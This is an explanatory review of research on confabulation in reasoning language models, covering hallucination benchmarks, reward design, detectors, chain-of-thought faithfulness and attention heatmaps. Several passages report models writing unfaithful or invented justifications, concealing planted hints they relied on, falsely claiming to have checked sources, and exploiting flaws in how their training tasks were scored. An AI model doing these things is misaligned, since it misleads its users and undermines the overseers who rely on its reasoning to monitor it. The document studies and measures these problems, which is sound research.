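Here *α* sets the relative weight of the two influences. Neither measures whether the claim is true, so a false claim can gain confidence if it follows from another false step or fits the wording of the question. This is a proposed model of the process, not something observed inside the network.

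The chains that ended in false answers contained more reflection. On the accurate questions that the models got wrong, they explicitly revisited earlier steps 9.3 times per chain, compared with 4.4 times in correctly answered controls. They also used more than twice as many hedging words, such as "perhaps". Harder questions could lead to both more hesitation and more mistakes, so this doesn't prove that reflection caused the errors.

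Lu and colleagues got more direct evidence by inserting corrections at three points in the chains and letting the models continue. The models accepted 71.8% of the edits but reversed the false outcome in only 22.5% of cases. Earlier edits had more influence than later ones. Sometimes the model accepted the correction but kept other false claims, and sometimes it rejected the correction and introduced new errors. Each chain contained about seven false claims, which may be why correcting one was rarely enough.

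### The rise in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card, a developer's report on safety tests and performance, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 had twice the hallucination rate of o1, an earlier reasoning model. The table uses OpenAI's reported figures. The declined share is the remainder, assuming that the hallucination rate is a percentage of all questions, which fits the totals.

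| Model on PersonQA | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | ~37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | ~8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | ~16% |

According to OpenAI, o3 made more claims overall, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The figures support this. Per hundred questions, o3 declined about 29 fewer than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If all the change came from questions that o1 had declined, o3 was right on about 41% of the additional questions it answered, whereas o1 was right on 75% of the questions it answered. Since o1 was also a reasoning model, the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the rise in wrong answers.

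Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on three tests. TruthfulQA and its Chinese equivalent, HalluQA, contain questions that invite false answers. In HaluEval, the model judges which of two answers is correct. The table shows some of the model pairs, and higher percentages are better.

| Non-reasoning → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
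|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → distilled Qwen 7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct → distilled Llama 8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

Li and Ng conclude that large-scale training in reasoning greatly increases hallucination. But they based that conclusion on six model pairs that did not include GPT-4o and o1, and a later table shows o1 doing better than GPT-4o on all three tests. The distilled models' scores are also suspiciously low. Guessing between two answers should give about 50% on HaluEval, so a score of 11.6% suggests that the low scores were partly due to unfinished or badly formatted answers.

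DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on other tests. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), R1 got 28.5% of SimpleQA questions right, compared with 23.8% for V3, and 79.0% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 76.8%. These results don't contradict the earlier one, because a model can recall more facts while also accepting more popular misconceptions.

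Yao and colleagues found that the training recipe made a large difference:

- All four models that first learned from example chains and then had reinforcement learning became more accurate on both tests, by 0.6 to 4.7 points.
- All three models that had reinforcement learning without the example chains became less accurate on TriviaQA, by 5.6 to 29.9 points.
- All five distilled models had lower average accuracy across the two tests, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

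Models trained with reinforcement learning alone were more likely to get stuck repeating a flawed line of thought or to give an answer that did not match their chain of thought. These figures count only right answers, so they don't show whether the other replies were false answers or refusals. The recipes also differed in their data and starting models, so the sequence of training stages may not fully explain the results.

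### Rewarding only the final answer

Li and Ng blame rewards that depend only on the final answer. They examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and found that most of the errors came from false intermediate steps. Less often, the reasoning was correct but the answer contradicted it, or the model reached the right answer and then kept reasoning until it reached a wrong one.

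They also analyse the training mathematically. Let *p* be the chance that a sampled answer is right. With a reward of 1 or 0, the average update is proportional to *p* and its standard deviation to √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The noise-to-signal ratio is therefore √((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is 1 when *p* is 50% and about 10 when *p* is 1%. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training doesn't change it. Li and Ng add that a model must keep its outputs varied to find right answers, which increases the risk of false ones. However, their proof assumes this need for variety.

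This analysis better explains why training may fail to correct an error than why it would create new ones. A more direct cause of new errors is that this reward, like plain accuracy grading, favours guessing over saying "I don't know". Training on solvable problems can therefore teach a model to attempt every problem.

Song and colleagues trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and afterwards all four refused fewer unanswerable questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8%, even though every prompt invited the model to say that it didn't know.

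They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the models for declining those. After this training, the same model declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and its accuracy on GSM8K school mathematics was 85%, compared with 90% after ordinary training. On SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions, it declined 99%, up from 9%. But the researchers measured accuracy on answerable questions only in mathematics, so part of the SelfAware result could come from the model declining factual questions whether or not they were answerable. Training with 10% unanswerable problems also failed in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, which still declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems.

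Li and Ng changed the reward for the chain itself. They split each chain into sentences and used an automatic verifier to compare them with Wikipedia passages. A supported sentence earned 1, a contradicted one −1 and a neutral one 0. Training encouraged supported sentences and discouraged contradicted ones, whether or not the final answer was right. Qwen2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. A model can therefore improve in both mathematics and truthfulness in the same training run. However, the method needs reliable evidence for each factual training question, which is much harder to supply than an answer key.

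### The reversal in GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares new and old models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing available. The table gives OpenAI's reported values. A "false claim" can contain a minor or a major error.

| Model | Trained to reason | Responses with a major error | Claims that were false | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
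| GPT-4o | No | 20.6% | 12.9% | 6.8 |
| o3 | Yes | 22.0% | 12.7% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | No | 11.6% | 9.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking | Yes | 4.8% | 4.5% | 7.2 |

GPT-5-thinking produced 78% fewer responses with a major error than o3. False claims fell by about 70%, from roughly 1.1 to 0.3 per response, while correct claims per response fell by only about 6%, so the model didn't improve by saying much less. On these prompts, o3 was only slightly worse than GPT-4o on major errors, so the clear increase on PersonQA barely appeared in ordinary use with browsing.

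A language model with web access graded the responses. Human reviewers agreed with its judgement on 75% of claims, and when OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the reviewers. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but ordinary grading errors would not easily explain a more than fourfold difference between GPT-5-thinking and o3.

GPT-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on long answers about people, objects and concepts, both with and without browsing, so browsing was not the only reason for the improvement. The gain was much smaller on SimpleQA without web access, where GPT-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. GPT-5 also gave more wrong answers than right ones on AA-Omniscience, so it still often guessed when it lacked an obscure fact.

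Among the smaller models, the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined far more SimpleQA questions than o4-mini. It declined about half, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini declined almost none, and got 24% right and 75% wrong.

These results are strong evidence that reasoning doesn't inevitably increase confabulation, because OpenAI trained GPT-5-thinking to reason by reinforcement learning too. They don't show how much reasoning itself contributed to the improvement, because OpenAI also trained the GPT-5 models to browse effectively and to make fewer factual errors from memory, and it did not publish a version without those changes.

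Yu and colleagues looked for a fairer comparison, in which changing one thing and holding the rest fixed improves reasoning but reduces factual reliability. None of the 58 sources they reviewed on this question established such a case, though they stress that this leaves open whether the tradeoff exists. The evidence so far suggests that developers can avoid most of the harm by rewarding truthfulness and abstention as well as correct solutions.

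### Finding errors in a given text

Reasoning can also help a model check someone else's text. Qiu and colleagues introduced HaluCheck, a benchmark in English and Chinese that includes passages with planted factual errors. They tested five Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the models located the false words more accurately and corrected them better. Giving the models web search results generally helped more than thinking did, as one would expect when a model lacks the relevant fact.

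Thinking also made the models' verdicts more definite. On descriptions of invented people and things, the models answered "uncertain" less often and more often said that the text contained false content. Those verdicts were correct, but every description in this part of the test was fabricated, so a model that called every description false would also have scored well. "Uncertain" earns half credit, so switching from it to a verdict of false content raises the score even if the model is no better at telling true descriptions from false ones. The test can't show whether thinking would also make a model more likely to reject a true description of an obscure person.

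## Does the written reasoning show when a model is confabulating?

Written reasoning sometimes exposes a confabulated answer, because it gives a reader steps to check. But a convincing chain of thought is weak evidence that the answer is true or that the model reached it the way the text describes. Prompting models to reason also made wrong answers harder to spot for many automatic detectors, which score how likely an answer is to be false. Written reasoning is most informative on tasks that a model can't do without writing out its steps.

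### Automatic detectors and reasoned answers

Step-by-step prompting usually makes a model more accurate. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) asked whether it also makes the remaining errors harder to detect. Their three prompts instructed the model to think step by step, to split the question into subproblems, or to do as many basic operations as possible in each step. They tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

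They began with multiple-choice questions and used the model's probability for its chosen option to detect wrong answers. The table shows results without reasoning and with the step-by-step prompt. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options, so a low value means it strongly favours one. The detection score is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%.

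| Model and test | Accuracy (%) | Entropy (×100) | Detection score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 97.7 | 24.0 → 6.6 | 86.0 → 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 80.8 → 91.6 | 46.9 → 21.4 | 80.0 → 76.1 |
| Distilled Llama 8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4 → 87.9 | 67.7 → 4.9 | 78.2 → 70.2 |
| Distilled Llama 8B, MMLU | 54.6 → 77.4 | 80.7 → 10.6 | 71.8 → 64.2 |

Fewer errors can reach the reader even when detection is weaker. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Llama's wrong answers fell from 9.5 to 2.3 per hundred with reasoning. Without reasoning, a detector would have to catch three-quarters of the errors to leave so few. Reasoning may correct the errors that were easiest to detect, which would lower the detection score without making the remaining errors harder to detect. But the distilled model also became more certain of its wrong answers, so this can't be the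 whole explanation.

The main experiment used open-ended questions and news summaries, with eight detectors that use no outside source. Some use the model's probabilities or internal activations, some use its stated confidence, and some compare repeated answers. Detection got worse in 440 of 768 combinations of model, prompt, task, detector and marking method, or 57%. The 768 seem to include combinations with no published result, because the tables give no stated-confidence scores for the distilled model or for the summaries. Without those, the figure is 440 of 726, or 61%. Random variation alone would lower about half the scores, so detection tended to get worse, but with many exceptions.

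Scores fell most often for the detector that asks the model how sure it is, dropping in 42 of 54 comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on PopQA, this detector's score fell from 76.8% to 65.1% with the step-by-step prompt. EigenScore, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, got worse in only 48 of 96 comparisons.

The results are somewhat uncertain because they depend on how answers were marked. Llama's accuracy on HaluEval rose from 30% to 37% when Cheng and colleagues matched the wording of answers, but from 40% to 77% when they compared meanings. Scores from both methods correlated only moderately with human marks, at about 0.7. Reasoning also didn't always improve accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the distilled model's truthfulness score fell from 56% to 21%, while its informativeness score rose from 95% to 98%.

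### Why a fluent argument hides the error

Once a model has written an argument that points to an answer, that answer is the natural continuation, whether or not the argument is sound. The full probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains that the model might have written:

*P*(answer | question) = Σ *P*(chain | question) × *P*(answer | question, chain)

Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of five arguments, and each leads to a different answer with 95% probability. A detector that uses the answer's probability after one argument will output 95%, although the model gives that answer in only about one run in five. The detector is mostly measuring how well the answer fits the argument.

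In one example from Cheng and colleagues, a model named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first. With the subproblem prompt, it wrote that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The experiment gave it no access to either site, so this claim was also a confabulation. Repeated sampling still produced the right film, *The Kentuckian*, in 3 of 15 attempts for one detector and 1 of 20 for another. Disagreement between complete runs can therefore reveal uncertainty that isn't visible in a single run.

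Another approach is to check the reasoning steps instead of the model's confidence. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) reports that, in models that reason about images, the rates of false content in the reasoning and in the answers had a correlation above 0.96. Associative steps, in which the model moved away from direct description, contained about five times as many errors as normal steps. The detector in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) judges each step and keeps a running estimate for the whole chain so far. Such a detector still needs a way to tell whether a step is true. A claim about what is in a picture can be checked against the image, but an invented date in a chain about an obscure person is as hard to check as the same date in an answer.

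### Good reasons for contradictory answers

A chain of thought can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for this without planting hints or editing the reasoning. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that reverse a comparison, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, so the right answer to one is yes and to the other no. They asked each question ten times, telling the model to reason before answering.

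One pair of questions asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. In a larger run of 200 responses per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no to the first question 198 times. In the example given, its written reasoning was based on the hemispheres the two places are in. It wrongly answered no to the second question 126 times, and one of those responses included the reasoning that "south of" meant little for places on different continents. If the model had really based its first answer on the hemispheres, the same reasoning should have led it to the correct second answer.

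Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards yes or no on similar questions, and the less accurate question had to be the one on which that lean gave the wrong answer. These are some of the rates:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
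| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

The lowest rates may reflect a few faulty questions, since the researchers estimate that about 2% of the set remained ambiguous. A change of wording could also lead a model to recall different facts. In the typical model, that might explain the roughly half of unfaithful pairs that differed only in the facts cited, but it can't explain the 18% in which the model cited the same facts and argued differently.

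When allowed to think for longer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes invented a reason for an answer instead of honestly declining to give one. With up to 1,024 thinking tokens, it failed to commit to yes or no at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With up to 64,000, this fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. The researchers read the responses and found questions that the model had declined for lack of information under the smaller limit but answered with made-up reasons under the larger one.

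Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition. One problem asked for which *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards, but the text contained no such examination. Its final answer, *n* = 1, was right. Reasoning models took fewer such shortcuts than ordinary models from the same developer in all three pairs tested.

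A reader who knows the mathematics can see that gap, and someone who asks both versions of a question can see the contradiction. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that reasoning text is more useful for discounting bad answers than for confirming good ones.

### Hints that the text leaves out

Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave 445 logic puzzles about the order of several objects to DeepSeek R1. Without a hint, it solved all but one. They then added a note that appeared to come from a developer, saying that the correct answer was A. This was true for 146 puzzles and false for 299. They recorded whether the reasoning mentioned the note and whether it showed the model rechecking its work.

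| What the note did | Reasoning mentioned the note | Reasoning included a recheck, without → with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the right answer | 2 of 146 (1.4%) | 62.3% → 45.2% |
| Gave a wrong answer | 283 of 299 (94.6%) | 62.9% → 99.7% |

The false note changed 31 correct answers to A. The reasoning mentioned the note in 30 of those cases, which would have given a reader ample warning. Sometimes the model worked out the right answer, failed to reconcile it with the note and gave A anyway.

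When the note was true, the reasoning almost never mentioned it, so a reader would have seen what looked like an independent solution. But the model also rechecked its work less often, which suggests that the note had an effect.

In other tests, models reported hints much less often. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, cites Anthropic work in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged a planted answer about 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 25%. Question difficulty may explain the difference. Cornish and Rogers' puzzles were easy, so a false hint contradicted a solution the model had already found, and the model had to address the conflict in its reasoning. When a model can't solve a question, it has no solution for the hint to contradict. The Anthropic team found that models mentioned hints less as questions got harder, and *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in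 Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning was more likely where the model's initial belief was weak. Models are also most likely to confabulate answers to such questions.

### When the model settles on an answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the written reasoning of nine open models with their internal activations on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each written step, they estimated how strongly the model favoured the correct answer using the logit lens, a technique that converts intermediate activations into probabilities for the next token. They treated a probability above 30% as commitment, and separately recorded whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet.

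The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. For example, if the internal probability passed 30% at step three of a ten-step chain and the answer first appeared at step seven, the measures would disagree on steps three to six, so agreement would be 60%. Actual agreement ranged from 4.4% for one model on planning problems to 91.6% for another on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions that depend heavily on knowledge.

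In 58% of the recorded mismatches, the internal signal barely changed while the text continued. Li and colleagues call these steps "confabulated", but the label refers to timing, and the sentences may still be true. Much of this text seems to have contributed little to the answer. Replacing it with other text left accuracy almost unchanged, and cutting the chain off there gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. The pattern was also hard to detect, as three language models that judged only the text put 82% of the inspected cases in a different category.

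The 61.9% figure doesn't measure how often explanations are false. The method tracks only the probability of the correct answer, so it can't show when a model settled on a wrong one. A model can also settle on an answer early and still give a true explanation, just as a person can see the answer to a problem at once and then write out a sound derivation. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which tested for early answers by cutting chains of thought short, also distinguishes reasoning that comes after the conclusion from reasoning that misrepresents it.

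### Is reasoning text an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that reasoning text alone can't explain an answer. They say an explanation must follow sound steps, include steps the answer depends on, and disclose every relevant cause. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it combined arithmetic with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

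"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" suggests that the transformer's design partly explains why written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. The network runs many computations in parallel, while text presents one line of argument. Several internal routes may lead to the same answer, so deleting a written step may not change it. The paper recommends testing whether the answer changes when researchers alter a step or the activations behind it. This matters in practice because the paper estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of the 42 papers on medicine.

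Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with a false one. In their own tests of three small models, at least 80% of the chains behind changed answers didn't mention the hint. But replacing such a chain with three dots often changed the answer again, in up to 60% of cases in one setting, so the text was more than decoration. To measure its influence, they split a hint's effect on the probability, *p*, of the hinted answer into two parts:

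direct effect = *p*(question with hint, original chain) − *p*(original question, original chain)

effect through the text = *p*(original question, chain written with hint) − *p*(original question, original chain)

When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, its effect through the reasoning text was clearly above zero for all three models on every task. A chain that never mentioned the professor still pushed the model towards the professor's answer. This is good evidence that reasoning text influences the answer and is not only a story added afterwards. However, a one-sided argument can carry a hint's influence without showing the reader where the conclusion came from.

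Zaman and Srivastava also show that sampling more chains can make it more likely that at least one mentions the hint. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor was close to 90%. If the rate were the same for every question, a single chain would mention the professor about 13% of the time, and most users read only one chain. Extra samples barely helped the small models when the hint was hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answers. The language model that judged whether chains mentioned hints had a precision of just 36%, but the main comparisons held when the researchers kept only chains with no hint words.

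METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) examines whether a chain of thought contains enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. In its experiments, which adapted Anthropic's, models almost always described their steps faithfully when the task was too complex to do without them. METR also built a detector that identified with high accuracy when a model had used a hint, even if the reasoning was unfaithful.

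A commenter on Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* argues that a model can use a simple hint within a single pass through the network, leaving no trace in the text, but that a long series of dependent steps has to be written out. Simple shortcuts can still be important, though. In that study, models learned to exploit flaws in how their training tasks were scored, and on most of the tasks they almost never mentioned doing so.

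The critics' evidence shows that reasoning text can't be relied on to give a complete and accurate account of how a model reached its answer, even on ordinary questions. The text is still useful, because a false step or a contradiction in it is a good reason to reject the answer. The defenders' strongest evidence comes from tasks where the model needs the written steps to reach the answer, such as a long calculation or a complicated plan. A model can invent a birthday or a book title without any written steps, so the defenders' argument gives readers little reason to trust the text for that kind of confabulation.

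## Do displays of attention, confidence or sources help people catch confabulation?

Displays can help people catch confabulation, but the measured gains are modest. Attention heatmaps helped users little, partly because they look much the same whether the model is right or wrong. Computer programs can extract more information from the same attention weights than people can. Warnings and checking tools can make readers more sceptical of false answers, but some people never use the tools.

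### Drawing an attention heatmap

A transformer gets its attention weights by comparing the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, including its own. The weight on token *j* is:

*aⱼ* = exp(*q* · *kⱼ* / √*d*) / Σ exp(*q* · *kᵢ* / √*d*)

The query *q* and the key *kⱼ* of token *j* are each lists of *d* numbers, and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. The product *q* · *kⱼ* multiplies entries in the same position and adds up the results, so it is large when the two lists are alike. Dividing by √*d* stops it from growing just because the lists are long. The exponential makes every result positive, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one.

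Take the text "Australia's capital is", treat each word as one token, and suppose the model is processing "is". Let *d* be 4 and the query be (1, 1, 1, 1). With these invented keys, the weights come out as follows:

| Word | Key | *q* · *k* | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 67% |
| capital | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
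| is | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |

The model adds up the three words' values in these proportions and passes the result on. A heatmap shades each word by its weight, so "Australia's" would be dark, "capital" pale and "is" almost white.

A real model repeats this calculation many times. Each layer contains several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) studied a small model with four layers of 12 heads each, which makes 48 sets of weights for every position. Somebody has to decide which of these to show, and different choices can give different pictures of the same answer. Ray and colleagues began with a common choice, the average over all heads in the last layer.

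### What a heatmap leaves out

The attention weights show which positions the model mixed and in what proportions, but not what the values contained or what later layers did with the mixture. With the weights in the example, a model might continue the sentence with "Canberra" or "Sydney", and the heatmap would look equally sensible either way.

Neither city appears in the text, so the model has to supply the name from its parameters. Many of these are in the feedforward layers, which process each position separately after attention has combined information across positions. A heatmap can't highlight the source of a fact recalled this way, because the source isn't in the input. It can only shade the words that prompted the recall. When ChatGPT invented a book by Harold Coward, a heatmap might well have highlighted his name and the phrase "dynamic canonicity", just as it might have for a real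 title.

Attention heatmaps are more useful when the answer should come from a supplied text, as in a summary, because the reader can start by checking the darkly shaded passages. The reader still has to compare those passages with the answer, since a model can draw on the right sentence and misreport it.

### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers also disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights do explain the output, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and changing the weights should change the output. They tested both predictions on models that classified texts, answered questions about a passage or judged whether one sentence followed from another.

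To test the first prediction, they measured each word's importance in two other ways. One was the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word. The other was how far the output moved when they deleted the word. They compared these rankings with the ranking by attention using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. Between attention and gradients, the average tau ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the class of text. A tau of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on just 70% of pairs.

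To test the second prediction, Jain and Wallace changed only the model's attention weights. In one example, a model correctly classified a film review as negative, and the heatmap highlighted "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". They found another set of weights that highlighted "was" instead and produced almost the same output. Shuffling the original weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In every dataset, they found many texts for which very different weights left the output almost unchanged.

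There were exceptions. When a model correctly identified diabetes from a hospital discharge summary, moving attention away from the highlighted words did change its prediction, probably because a few words strongly indicated the disease.

The relationship was probably weak because the models combined information from different words before the attention step. They were recurrent networks that read the text in both directions, so the numbers for "waste" could already reflect every other word in the review. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately, the average tau rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Transformers also mix information between positions, in layer after layer. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, cite earlier work which found that attention weights in a transformer's deeper layers often become nearly uniform and correlate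 weakly with other measures of importance.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in the same year. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) cites their reply to support the view that attention weights can be useful explanations under certain conditions. Jain and Wallace had themselves acknowledged some reasons this view might be right. A trained model might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights they constructed. A prediction may also have several good explanations, and a heatmap could show one of them. Gradients are not a perfect measure of importance, so disagreement with them doesn't prove that attention is misleading.

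These objections weaken the claim in Jain and Wallace's title, but readers can still misread a heatmap. It accurately shows the weights the model used in one step of its computation. But if quite different weights would have given the same output, a reader who calls the darkest word the reason for that output is probably claiming too much.

### Do heatmaps help users?

Even a heatmap that explains an answer poorly could warn people of errors if it looked different when the model was wrong. Ray and colleagues tested this with a model that answered questions about photographs. They showed people a photograph and a question, with or without a heatmap, and asked them to predict whether the model would answer correctly, with a bonus for accurate predictions. People were right 57.2% of the time without a heatmap and 56.9% with one.

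People tended to expect a right answer when the heatmap highlighted the part of the photograph that mattered, but the model attended to that part almost as much when it was wrong. Ray and colleagues compared the heatmaps with records of where humans looked to answer the same questions. The average correlation was 0.32 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones. In one case, the model's attention was correctly on the truck in the picture, but it answered "pickup" when the vehicle was a dump truck.

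They then added an "error map", which highlights the parts of the image that the model is likely to misinterpret. To make it, they trained a separate network to predict when the model would fail and mapped the image regions that led to each prediction. They combined the error map with two new kinds of attention map, one from the most informative attention head and one from a network trained to imitate where humans look.

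| What people saw | Predictions that were right | Wrong answers they expected to be wrong | Right answers they expected to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.2% | 49.3% | 36.0% |
| Standard attention map | 56.9% | 49.6% | 36.8% |
| Best single head and error map | 60.0% | 60.4% | 40.5% |
| Human-like map and error map | 60.1% | 55.1% | 34.8% |

The paper's abstract reports an expected improvement of 30%, but the share of correct predictions rose by only about three percentage points. With the single-head map, people anticipated 11 more wrong answers in a hundred, but they also distrusted more of the right ones. Combining it with the human-like map produced a smaller gain on wrong answers but did not make people distrust more right ones. The human-like map alone would probably have helped little, because it looked relevant whether the answer was right or wrong (its correlations with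 human gaze were 0.57 and 0.54, respectively).

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran a study with 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool. A neural network identified birds in photographs, and participants tried to learn when it would be right. One group saw only the network's predictions, and eight other groups also saw explanations. Five of the eight saw heatmaps, each made by a different method, and none of the five predicted the network's successes and failures significantly better than the group without explanations.

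People did better with explanations naming the concepts that influenced the prediction, such as stripes, or showing what change to the image would have led to a different answer. Participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and the other three explanations between 6.1 and 7.4. The heatmaps came from methods that estimate which pixels mattered, not from attention weights as the paper's title suggests, so the study is better evidence about heatmaps in general than about attention. With around 20 people in each group, it could also have missed a small benefit.

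Carvallo and colleagues asked five medical experts to sort 200 research articles each by type of study, such as randomised trial or systematic review. A transformer suggested a category and gave its probability, and the interface marked the words in the abstract that had received the most attention weight. After each article, the experts rated how helpful these aids had been from 1 to 5. Average ratings for the marked words peaked at around 3 and were often closer to 2. Average ratings for the probability were more than 4 for every type of article.

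The experts also gave higher ratings when the interface marked words with shaded backgrounds or darker text than when it put bars under them, although people can generally judge the length of a bar more precisely than a shade. However, the study measured what the experts found helpful, not how many mistakes they caught. The model classified about 97% of documents correctly in earlier tests, so the experts would have had few mistakes to catch.

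None of these three studies tested confabulation by a current chatbot. The models they tested gave short answers about pictures, named birds or categorised documents. The problem Ray and colleagues identified could easily affect chatbots too, since a model that invents a detail about a person will often be attending to that person's name.

### Close attention and wrong answers

A simple display of how much a model attends to an image may not warn users of errors, because a model can attend strongly to the image and still make things up. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases, which contradict a common theory that models that describe images make things up when they attend too little to the picture. Asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body, the model LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "Yes", with a probability of 58%. Its attention to the image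 stayed high as the wrong answer formed, and that attention peaked at the layer that produced the answer.

Cao and colleagues then looked at a larger set of questions that the model got wrong. They read off the answer that each layer favoured, before the computation had finished. The layer with the most attention to the image favoured the right answer 7.7% of the time, and the layer where attention varied most smoothly across the image favoured it 43% of the time. The 7.7% shows that a model can attend strongly to an image and still get the answer wrong. It doesn't show that close attention causes mistakes, because the final answer was wrong in all these cases and layers near the end were therefore bound to do badly.

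The more useful signal was how sharply attention changed from one patch of the image to the next. People would struggle to judge this by eye across dozens of layers, but a program can calculate it at every step.

### Detectors that read attention

Programs can also use attention to detect errors in text. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait. The right answer was gloves and a dagger, but the model wrote "falcon". In one attention head of the 29th layer, each new token had attended strongly to the token before it, but this attention dropped sharply at "falcon".

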